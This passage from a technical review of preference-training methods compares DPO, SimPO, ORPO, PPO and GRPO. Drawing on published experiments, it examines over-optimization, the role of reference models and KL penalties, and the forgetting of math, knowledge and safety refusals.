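Several papers from 2024 looked for drift in DPO by checking responses outside the pairs. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved that DPO's loss has minimizers that RLHF could never produce, a result close to the coverage argument above. They then trained a small network on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses, where the pairs covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. A reward model trained on the same pairs also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO's KL penalty limited the effect of these errors.

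On real data, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to put safety before helpfulness, using the SafeRLHF dataset. The starting model, fine-tuned on general instructions, answered safely 41.6% of the time. DPO raised this only to 55.4%, while PPO raised it to 99.5%. When they fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe responses before applying DPO, the rate reached 71.8%. They attribute this improvement to a smaller gap between the model's responses and the dataset's, but the extra fine-tuning also taught the model safe answers directly.

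Repeating DPO on new responses, written by the policy and labeled by a reward model, helped more. The safety rate reached 99.7% in the second round. Each round used the latest policy as the reference, so these gains did not depend on staying close to the original model. Helpfulness remained well below PPO's.

The most extreme result came from programming. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B on correct and incorrect solutions from CodeContests, a set of competition problems. For each problem, the model wrote 1,000 programs, ten of which counted as submissions. It solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After one epoch of DPO it solved none, and many of its programs were meaningless.

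A score of zero shows that the output had collapsed, but it doesn't reveal the cause. Poor settings can also badly degrade a model trained with a KL penalty. In the same paper, a basic version of PPO lowered the model's score on the introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the training signal, using larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised the score to 44.4%. Updating the reference model added 2.1 points, even though it weakened the constraint keeping the policy close to the starting model.

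In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) tracked the response probabilities of a toy policy throughout DPO training. The policy chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four responses were preferred, four were rejected, and two never appeared in a pair. Over 500 epochs, the preferred responses first gained probability and then lost it, while the two unseen responses gained. The effect was mild when the preferred and rejected responses each started with a probability of 0.12. The results were worse when either group started at 0.02, which was meant to imitate data from another source.

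The paper explains this drift through the gradient of DPO's loss with respect to each response's probability. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit, while the preferred response's gradient vanishes. The paper derives a similar imbalance for SimPO. But DPO's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size, so much of this imbalance comes from using probabilities instead of log-probabilities. The paper's appendix likewise finds that the token-level gradients for the two responses have the same scale. The toy run still demonstrates the drift, even if this explanation is weak.

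Yan and colleagues also tested how the source of the pairs affects real models. They trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems, with answers from Baichuan2-33B, the dataset's own solutions or a weaker model, Qwen 7B. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 rated as fully correct.

| Preferred responses from | Rejected responses from | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
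| No preference training | – | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen 7B | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen 7B | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Pairs written entirely by Baichuan2-33B worked best for both models, and the rejected responses' log-probabilities fell most slowly with them. The smaller model may have improved partly because these pairs came from a larger, stronger model in the same family. The 33B model's results are therefore a cleaner test of whether a model should train on its own responses. They show a weaker effect, since pairs with none of its own responses still improved its score by 2 points.

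### Quality rises and then falls

None of these experiments measures how quality changes as a policy moves further away. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured this for RLHF by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimized a policy against the second model and tracked the gold score, which falls when the policy is over-optimized.

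Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs from the TL;DR dataset. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method whose loss is zero past a fixed margin, each at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

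For all three methods, the win rate tended to rise and then fall as the KL divergence grew. The 1B model reached the highest divergences and over-optimized almost immediately. The 6.9B model over-optimized less, and with IPO it did so little or not at all. A test of DPO and SLiC with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data showed the same overall pattern.

The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates:

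$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. For positive $b$, the curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero when the KL divergence is $e^2\approx7.4$ times as large as at the peak. This curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. The data are therefore stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for this exact formula.

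With small values of $\beta$, which allow more divergence, the 6.9B models did best after only a quarter of the epoch, or about 180 updates. The learning rate warmed up over the first 150 of these. A single epoch is therefore not always short enough to prevent over-optimization.

In DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between win rate and either the loss or the accuracy of the implicit reward. In IPO, they found a weak relation between accuracy and win rate, but it disappeared when they compared models of the same size. Someone who watches only these training statistics would miss the decline in win rate.

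Win rates showed the same rise and fall when plotted against the drop in log-probability of held-out preferred responses. The held-out measurement can miss drift, but here it tracked over-optimization, probably because SFT on the same kind of summaries had brought the starting model close to the preferred responses.

One possible cause is that the policy exaggerates simple features of the preferred responses. Length explained much more of the implicit reward of the model's own samples at 1B parameters than at larger sizes. A version of DPO that corrects for length changed the curve but still over-optimized, so length wasn't the only problem.

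These experiments did not include SimPO or ORPO, and Meng and colleagues' comparison used held-out responses. Even together, they don't show whether DPO or SimPO moves the policy further from the starting model on responses the policy generates. A direct test would be to train a policy with each method on the same pairs, sample responses from each policy, and compute the log-probabilities of those samples under the policy and the starting model. This measurement requires the starting model even for SimPO, which trains without a reference model.

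### Entropy in place of KL during online training

Çağatan and Akgün tested how much a reference model matters when the policy generates new responses throughout training. SimPO's loss corresponds to an objective with an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty, so they ran that objective online. They used the same three sizes of Pythia model and the same summarization task as Rafailov and colleagues. With $r_\phi$ for the reward model's score, the two versions gave each response a reward of

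$$r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r_\phi(x,y)-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The second version divides by length so that longer responses don't get a larger bonus. The KL coefficient was 0.05, and the entropy coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.5.

| Model | KL penalty, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | Entropy bonus, $10^{-6}$ | Entropy bonus, $10^{-7}$ | Entropy bonus, $5\times10^{-8}$ |
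|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | stable | over-optimized | stable | – |
| Pythia 2.8B | stable | over-optimized | over-optimized | over-optimized |
| Pythia 6.9B | stable | over-optimized | stable | – |

At 2.8B parameters, none of the runs with an entropy bonus beat the SFT model, even at a learning rate 20 times lower than the one that worked with a KL penalty. At 1B, the lower rate produced better summaries than the SFT model, but so did a run without the bonus, so the low learning rate kept that model stable. The entropy bonus shrank during stable runs and grew during over-optimized ones.

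The KL term pulls a drifting policy back toward the reference model, but the entropy term does not. Suppose the policy gives a log-probability of −40 to two 50-token responses, an ordinary summary and a piece of odd text, while the reference model gives the summary −45 and the odd text −200. At $\beta=0.05$, the KL term subtracts 0.25 from the summary's reward and 8 from the odd text's. The entropy term adds 0.04 to both, because it depends only on the policy's probability. If the policy then spreads over many kinds of odd text, each becomes less likely and the entropy bonus increases.

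Only the entropy term is divided by length, so it was probably much weaker than the KL term in many of the runs, which may explain some of the difference in stability. But a stronger entropy bonus would favor more varied text and wouldn't draw the policy back to the starting model.

In the first of two checks on the cause, Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that the reward favored a less varied policy. If any such term made training unstable, the reversed version should have failed too. At 1B, it trained stably at $10^{-6}$ with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and the smaller coefficient gave win rates competitive with the KL penalty's. At 2.8B, no coefficient gave a stable improvement. Small ones stalled learning, and large ones led to over-optimization. The sign therefore mattered at 1B, but the reversed term was not a general replacement for the reference model.

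The other check concerned the size of the updates. The training algorithm uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a set fraction in one update, normally 20%. Small changes can still add up over many updates if nothing counteracts them. With an entropy bonus, the divergence between successive versions of the policy kept growing. For the 2.8B model, the researchers tightened the limit to as little as 0.01%, and the policy still drifted and over-optimized.

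These results come from one task and one family of models, with one random seed per setting. The 2.8B model did worse than both the smaller and the larger model, which could be chance. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries. The researchers tried to extend the tests to Anthropic's dialogue data but couldn't reproduce DPO's published results there. The evidence is strongest for the 2.8B model, which failed at all six entropy coefficients.

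### Why SimPO can still work offline

SimPO has no restoring force either, yet it often performs well. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed dataset and the target margin partly replace the reference model. In online training, the policy can produce text that the reward model overrates, and each new batch then reinforces it. SimPO avoids this feedback loop because its loss scores only the responses in the dataset, though unseen text can still gain probability as a side effect.

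They base their argument about margins on the reference model's offsets in DPO. When they trained Pythia 1B this way, the average offset in each batch stayed within a fairly narrow range. They conclude that the reference may mainly supply a limited margin in offline training, and that SimPO's fixed $\gamma$ can serve a similar purpose.

However, batch averages hide differences between pairs. The average of 64 independent pairs varies only one-eighth as much as the individual offsets. The summaries in this dataset are also short, so their offsets are probably smaller than those of long chat answers. Çağatan and Akgün describe the reference margin as typically negative, while SimPO's $\gamma$ is positive, so the two have opposite effects on how long a pair keeps influencing training.

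Their own offline runs suggest that the learning rate matters more than the margin. They trained Pythia 1B with SimPO on the summarization data at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which works well for DPO. SimPO over-optimized at every margin $\gamma$ from 0 to 2, the log-probabilities of the responses fell sharply, and larger margins made this worse. At $2\times10^{-7}$ it did much better, and a suitable margin then helped. This small model therefore needed a low learning rate to stay stable, even with a fixed dataset and a target margin. The highest workable rate also varies, since one of SimPO's successful Llama 3 setups used a higher learning rate than DPO did.

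## Which abilities and behaviors survive with and without a reference

Preference training can change a model's knowledge (the facts it can state), skills (such as solving a word problem in several steps), default style (such as answer length and formatting) and safety behavior (which requests it refuses). These can change independently. Losing a fact is nearly always bad, but longer answers may be what the labelers wanted.

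Measured change also depends on the baseline, which is usually the starting model rather than the pretrained base model. A paper's wording can hide this. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) calls its starting model the base model, but in the language experiments that model was Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) shows how much the choice of reference can matter. Yamamoto and Kawahara gave Llama 3 8B Instruct further pretraining on synthetic text about 265 articles, then trained it with a variant of DPO, using the further-pretrained model as the reference. The average score on six standard benchmarks fell by 6.3 points during further pretraining and by another 0.8 points during preference training. The preference stage therefore largely preserved the model it started from, including the damage from further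 pretraining.

### Mathematics scores after DPO, SimPO, ORPO and CPO

Meng and colleagues tested their 2024 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, with five worked examples in each prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last row, a better ranking model labeled the pairs.

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | ORPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
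| Mistral-Base | 28.13 | 21.76 | 22.21 | 42.15 | 33.06 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.49 | 40.33 | 35.25 | 36.85 | 38.74 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.32 | 38.67 | 31.54 | 50.04 | 46.93 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.69 | 49.81 | 50.72 | 64.59 | 67.40 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, relabeled pairs | 68.69 | 54.51 | 55.65 | 66.72 | 67.78 |

On Llama-3-Instruct with the original pairs, DPO lost 19 points, SimPO 18, ORPO 4 and CPO 1. DPO, which lost the most, is the only one of the four methods with a reference model. These runs damaged the model's knowledge much less than this skill. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, was 67.06 before training and between 65.63 and 67.05 after it.

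ORPO and CPO have an SFT term, unlike DPO and SimPO. The methods also differ in other ways, so the cleanest test is to add an SFT term to SimPO and change nothing else. With the relabeled pairs, this raised SimPO's GSM8K score from 55.65 to 64.06, recovering about two-thirds of the drop. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 66.51 to 66.74, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell by about 12 points. Neither version has a reference model, so the GSM8K recovery can't have come from one.

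The SFT term may have helped because of where the responses came from. In the Instruct setups, the starting model generated both responses in every pair. The average log-probability of a model's own samples is lower under the policy than under that model by exactly the forward KL divergence between the two, so an SFT loss on such samples reduces that divergence. In SimPO the match is approximate, because the SFT term uses only the best of five samples. The term still pulls the policy back toward the starting model, without loading a second copy of that model during training.

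In the Base setups, other models wrote the responses, so an SFT term teaches the policy to imitate their text. That may be how ORPO raised Mistral-Base from 28 to 42. If so, the policy learned a new skill rather than retaining an old one, and the gain isn't evidence that SFT terms prevent forgetting.

### Exceptions and noise

Several results conflict with the idea that the SFT term protects mathematical ability and the reference does nothing. On Llama-3-Base, SimPO scored 7 points below DPO. On Mistral-Instruct, DPO lost almost nothing, while SimPO lost 5 points and ORPO lost nearly 4, despite its SFT term. Meng and colleagues write that almost every approach except ORPO lost mathematical ability in at least one setup, but in their table ORPO scores below the starting model in both Instruct setups.

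There are more exceptions among the other methods tested. RRHF, an older method that ranks responses by average log-probability, has an SFT term but no reference, and it cut Mistral-Base's score from 28 to 5. KTO, which learns from responses individually marked as good or bad, raised the same model's score to 39 with a reference and no SFT term.

Averages over groups of methods are a little more informative. The first group below is DPO, IPO, KTO and R-DPO (DPO with a length correction). The second is RRHF, SLiC-HF (an early ranking method), CPO and ORPO.

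| Starting model | Before training | Reference, no SFT term (mean of 4) | SFT term, no reference (mean of 4) | SimPO (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 34.9 | 47.5 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 52.2 | 66.2 | 50.7 |

The group with an SFT term did much better on the two Llama models and about the same on the two Mistral models. SimPO scored below both group averages on all four models, so the reference may have a small benefit. But the methods within a group vary widely, and R-DPO did worse than SimPO on two of the four models. The table also has no method with both a reference and an SFT term, which would help separate their effects.

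Each number comes from a single training run. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of problems alone, and the one-point gaps between DPO and SimPO are too small to show a real difference. Scores would also vary if the training were repeated. On a different benchmark, Yamamoto and Kawahara found a standard deviation of 1.75 points between three runs that differed only in their random seed. If GSM8K varied as much, gaps of less than about six points would be hard to trust. SimPO's deficit on Llama-3-Base is just larger than that, but both Mistral-Instruct exceptions are smaller.

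### Tuning for chat, and the learning rate

Meng and colleagues searched for the best learning rate separately for each method and judged their models mainly on chat benchmarks, so the mathematics scores come from models that weren't tuned for mathematics. After users reported that the released Llama 3 SimPO models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge, Meng and colleagues repeated the training at lower learning rates. This time they tested the models on GSM8K and MMLU without worked examples.

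| Llama-3-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K, no examples | MMLU, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate $4\times10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, $5\times10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, $10^{-6}$ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, SimPO gained almost 19 points on chat and lost 1.5 in mathematics. Doubling the rate added another 9 points on chat but lowered the mathematics score by nearly 20. Using the lower rate seems a better compromise than adding the SFT term, which left the chat score at 41.4 and recovered only part of the loss in mathematics, although the two mathematics tests used different prompts.

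DPO is just as sensitive to the learning rate. Yamamoto and Kawahara tested this on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts that the model has to answer from memory. Their model answered 56.2% correctly before preference training. After a full epoch of standard DPO, it scored 47.0% at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 54.6% at $5\times10^{-7}$ and 56.3% at $2.5\times10^{-7}$. All three runs used the same reference model and a $\beta$ of 0.1, so neither explains the difference. A gap between DPO and SimPO could likewise come from training each method at the learning rate that gave it the best chat scores.

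The starting model matters too. Neither DPO nor SimPO visibly harmed Gemma 2 9B. Its GSM8K score was 87.4 before training, 88.5 after DPO and 88.0 after the released SimPO run, while its MMLU score fell from 72.7 to 72.2 with both methods. Even when SimPO used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the GSM8K score stayed at 87.4.

### Forgetting under DPO and instruction tuning

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, measured forgetting much more broadly, with 28 benchmarks covering knowledge and reasoning, default behavior, and following instructions and formats. They trained seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data mixed with general data. Each model went through one epoch of DPO, one epoch of instruction tuning, or instruction tuning followed by DPO. They report results as percentage changes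 from the original instruct model's score, so a fall from 80% to 76% counts as −5%.

DPO did far less damage than instruction tuning. When Thede and colleagues repeated the comparison using the same number of examples, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size for both methods, the average change was −2.7% for DPO and −12.7% for instruction tuning.

The results differed widely between abilities, which the averages do not show. In the legal domain, DPO largely preserved knowledge and mathematics and lowered Llama's reasoning score by only 1.2%. Multilingual performance fell by about 9% in some models after DPO and by up to 29% after instruction tuning.

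Thede and colleagues attribute DPO's mildness to its implicit constraint toward the reference model, but their comparison with instruction tuning can't isolate that constraint. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate a given text in full, however improbable the text is under the model. DPO compares two responses, and a pair has little further effect on training once the margin is wide enough. SimPO makes a similar comparison without a reference and might have been just as mild. The DPO settings also list an "RPO α" of 0.2, which in common training software is the weight of an added SFT term, but the loss printed in the paper has no such term. The main DPO runs used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-7}$, below the lowest rate that Meng and colleagues tried.

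These experiments test Meng and colleagues' suggestion that varied preference data helps a model keep its general abilities. Thede and colleagues replaced their legal mixture with general data from Tulu 3, a large public collection, and found no consistent benefit, because the general data helped some abilities and hurt others. Removing the general half of the instruction mixture and the general part of the preference mixture also had mixed effects.

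Yamamoto and Kawahara likewise mixed general preference pairs into their training, a technique called replay. Replayed pairs made up almost half of the training pairs in the QuALITY run, where the preference stage lowered the six-benchmark average by only 0.8 points. They credit replay with part of this stability but didn't measure how much. In a second experiment, on facts that change over time, the same number of replayed pairs made up about a tenth of a much larger dataset, and the average fell by 1.3 points.

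An average drop of 0.8 points can hide a large loss of mathematical skill. When Meng and colleagues applied DPO to Llama-3-Instruct, the average across the same six benchmarks fell by just 1 point, but the score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, fell by 19. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 7 points, and three other benchmarks also improved.

Thede and colleagues tested two ways of limiting how much a model changes without using a reference in the loss. They averaged the weights of instruction-tuned models with those of the originals, and in other runs they trained only a small set of added parameters (a technique called LoRA). In both cases, stronger limits reduced forgetting but also reduced what the model learned about law. SimPO's chat scores at different learning rates show much the same tradeoff.

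### Answer length, refusals and calibration

A reference model doesn't necessarily preserve the starting model's style. The table shows how much the average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 changed in Meng and colleagues' runs.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | ORPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | +62% | +104% | +61% | +100% |
| Mistral-Instruct | +8% | +31% | +21% | +94% |
| Llama-3-Base | +46% | +66% | +50% | +131% |
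| Llama-3-Instruct | −2% | −5% | −2% | +13% |

DPO changed answer length less than SimPO on all four models, but it still lengthened Mistral-Base's answers by more than 50%. ORPO, which uses no reference, produced answers close in length to DPO's on three of the four models. CPO lengthened answers the most on three models, as expected of a method with neither length normalization nor a reference to cancel the effect of length. The starting model and the data seem to matter more than the method. The two Base models initially wrote short answers and were trained on pairs written by other models, while Llama-3-Instruct already wrote long answers and was trained on its own. In CapTrack's legal runs, DPO shortened answers by up to 7%.

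Safety behavior can also shift. CapTrack tests this with 200 unsafe requests from HarmBench. After DPO on legal data, refusals fell by 7.1% for Llama and 1.1% for Qwen, relative to the original models. These drops were much smaller than the collapse in refusals when Razin and colleagues trained on pairs of refusals, but they happened with a reference model, a low learning rate and data unrelated to harmful requests.

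CapTrack compares DPO with instruction tuning, so it has no matching figure for a method without a reference. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO doesn't explicitly consider safety and that their training data is mostly about helpfulness, but they see its high TruthfulQA scores as a hopeful sign. With the original pairs, Llama-3-Instruct's score rose from 51.7 to 60.7 after SimPO, 59.0 after DPO and 54.4 after ORPO. On Mistral-Base, however, DPO scored higher than SimPO. A model that avoids misconceptions may also still help with a dangerous request. Refusal rates don't measure jailbreak resistance either, since a jailbreak disguises a request or otherwise gets around a refusal the model would normally give.

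The evidence on calibration, meaning how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right, is also indirect. Meng and colleagues suspect that a large target margin in SimPO makes the policy's likelihoods less well calibrated. They base this on the flatter distribution of log-probabilities they saw at high margins, and they left the question to later work. Response lengths became more uniform in CapTrack's instruction-tuning runs, which hints at less variety, but those runs didn't compare preference methods.

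### On-policy data or a small divergence

Reinforcement learning can preserve abilities even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings, some by SFT on given answers and others by GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The GRPO runs rewarded only correct answers and had no KL term. When compared at equal performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their scores on unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT models lost more as they improved on the new task.

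One proposal is that forgetting depends on how far the policy has moved from the starting model on the new task's prompts, measured by the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. In a small image-classification task, a curve based on this number explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whatever the training method. For the language models tested, it explained 71%.

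On-policy training (training on fresh samples from the current policy) tends to keep this divergence small. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 40% of the time. Among policies that always solve it, the closest in reverse KL keeps the correct answers in their old proportions, at a divergence of $\log(1/0.4)\approx0.92$ nats. A policy that is also always correct, but only ever gives one textbook solution that the starting model assigned a probability of $10^{-60}$, has a divergence of 138 nats. Reinforcement learning tends toward the first kind of policy because it reinforces correct answers the model already produces, while SFT may pull the model toward the second.

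Fresh samples and small divergence usually go together, so Shenfeld and colleagues tried to separate them. In the image task, they calculated which correct labels would require the smallest change from the starting model. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, even though the labels were fixed in advance. SFT on data from a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that divergence matters more than the origin of the samples, and that on-policy training helps by keeping divergence low.

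Lai and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation, that reinforcement learning forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by comparing on-policy and offline methods with and without such negative examples. The on-policy methods retained more, including one that learned only from correct answers. DPO and SimPO are offline methods with negative examples, so we shouldn't expect their rejected responses alone to protect old abilities.

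Pairs written by the starting model are on-policy only at the first update, because the policy changes after that while the pairs stay fixed. Training on such pairs does not reliably preserve math ability. All the Instruct models trained on their own responses, yet DPO lowered the GSM8K score by 19 points on Llama-3-Instruct, barely lowered it on Mistral-Instruct and did not lower it on Gemma 2. When Thede and colleagues ran GRPO on their medium-sized models in CapTrack, average forgetting was about the same as with DPO, and some models lost more of their ability to follow instructions and formats. GRPO trains on fresh samples, but this was evidently not enough to make it cause less forgetting than offline DPO with a low learning rate.

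The divergence account fits the learning-rate results better, since a higher rate moves the policy further. Nobody has shown this directly for the SimPO runs, because Meng and colleagues didn't report divergences for the models in their learning-rate table. The account also has limits. Shenfeld and colleagues used rewards that checked whether an answer was correct, whereas the learned reward model in Çağatan and Akgün's summarization experiments could score odd text too highly. In those experiments, the policy drifted badly during online training with an entropy bonus, even though every sample was fresh.

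### Lost or only suppressed

A lower benchmark score may mean that a model has lost an ability, or only that it no longer shows the ability under the test's conditions. Results that allow a comparison are rare, but Meng and colleagues tested one SimPO model both with and without worked examples. It was the Llama-3-Instruct model trained on relabeled pairs at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

| Test | Before training | After SimPO | Change |
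|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 67.1 | 66.5 | −0.6 |
| MMLU, no examples | 61.7 | 54.9 | −6.8 |
| GSM8K, five examples | 68.7 | 55.7 | −13.0 |
| GSM8K, no examples | 78.5 | 57.4 | −21.1 |

The model kept almost all its knowledge when the prompt included examples, but lost 7 points without them. Most of the apparent loss of knowledge therefore looks like a change in how the model responds to a question without examples. The loss in mathematics was large in both tests, so examples alone don't restore that skill. The two tests come from different evaluation programs and may differ in other ways.

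One such difference is the chat template, the fixed layout of markers that shows a chat model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. Meng and colleagues list a template mismatch as a possible cause of the poor mathematics scores. A benchmark that omits the template, or uses another one, tests the model on a format it didn't see in preference training. A method that ties good behavior closely to the template would then seem to have destroyed more of the model's ability than it did.

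Yamamoto and Kawahara study the same distinction for facts. In their second experiment, they used further pretraining to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer played for in which years. The model then answered 88.5% of questions correctly. They next built preference pairs with the correct answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one, and ran standard DPO with this model as the reference. But 85% of the model's answers were already right and differed from the preferred response only in style, so DPO lowered the probability of correct facts along with their wording. Accuracy fell to 73.8%.

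The method reverses the preference on pairs where the rejected answer is correct. If a fraction $p$ of the rejected answers is wrong, each reversed pair gets a weight of $p/(1-p)$, here about 0.17, so that the pushes toward the two styles cancel at the start of training. Another term keeps correct rejected answers from becoming less likely than under the reference. With this loss, accuracy rose to 98.2%. The damage from standard DPO varied with how many of the rejected answers were correct. It was 36 points on Qwen3 8B, where 87% were correct, and 1 point on a small Gemma 4 model, where only 27% were.

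They argue that preference training mostly changes access to knowledge and leaves the stored knowledge alone. Part of the argument is a bound on the optimum of the KL-penalized objective. The reference model itself gets its expected reward with no penalty, so the optimal policy has to do at least as well. If $\Delta r$ is its gain in expected reward, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

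By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of answers can differ between the trained model and its reference by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At a divergence of 2 nats this limit reaches 1 and rules out no change. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward gain of 0.2 is enough to allow that divergence. The bound that links reward gain to divergence also applies to the exact optimum, and a DPO run can move much further from the reference, as Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge.

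Their experiments are better evidence, but they don't show that facts suppressed by standard DPO can be recovered, because the successful runs started from the model before DPO had harmed it. Testing recovery would require taking the damaged model and checking whether a few examples in the prompt, or brief training on unrelated questions, brought the facts back. Lost formatting explains some of the damage in the QuALITY experiment, where only 59% to 84% of responses in some standard DPO runs contained an answer in the required form.

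CapTrack reports some recovery after DPO. Llama's instruction-following score was 13.5% below the original model's after instruction tuning, and 1.7% below after a further round of DPO. The share of relevant information in its answers went from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above. DPO may have revived the old behavior, or the preference data may have taught it again.

The reference model may have helped in this case. Thede and colleagues describe DPO's reference as the original instruct checkpoint. If they also used it after instruction tuning, DPO started from a different model than its reference. Suppose instruction tuning had lowered the margin on a pair from −10 to −40. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO would begin with a weight of 0.95 on that pair and 0.05 on a pair whose margin had risen by 30. Training would then concentrate on the pairs where instruction tuning had moved the model away from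 the preferred response. SimPO doesn't use the original margins, so a SimPO run from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint would show how much of the recovery depends on them.
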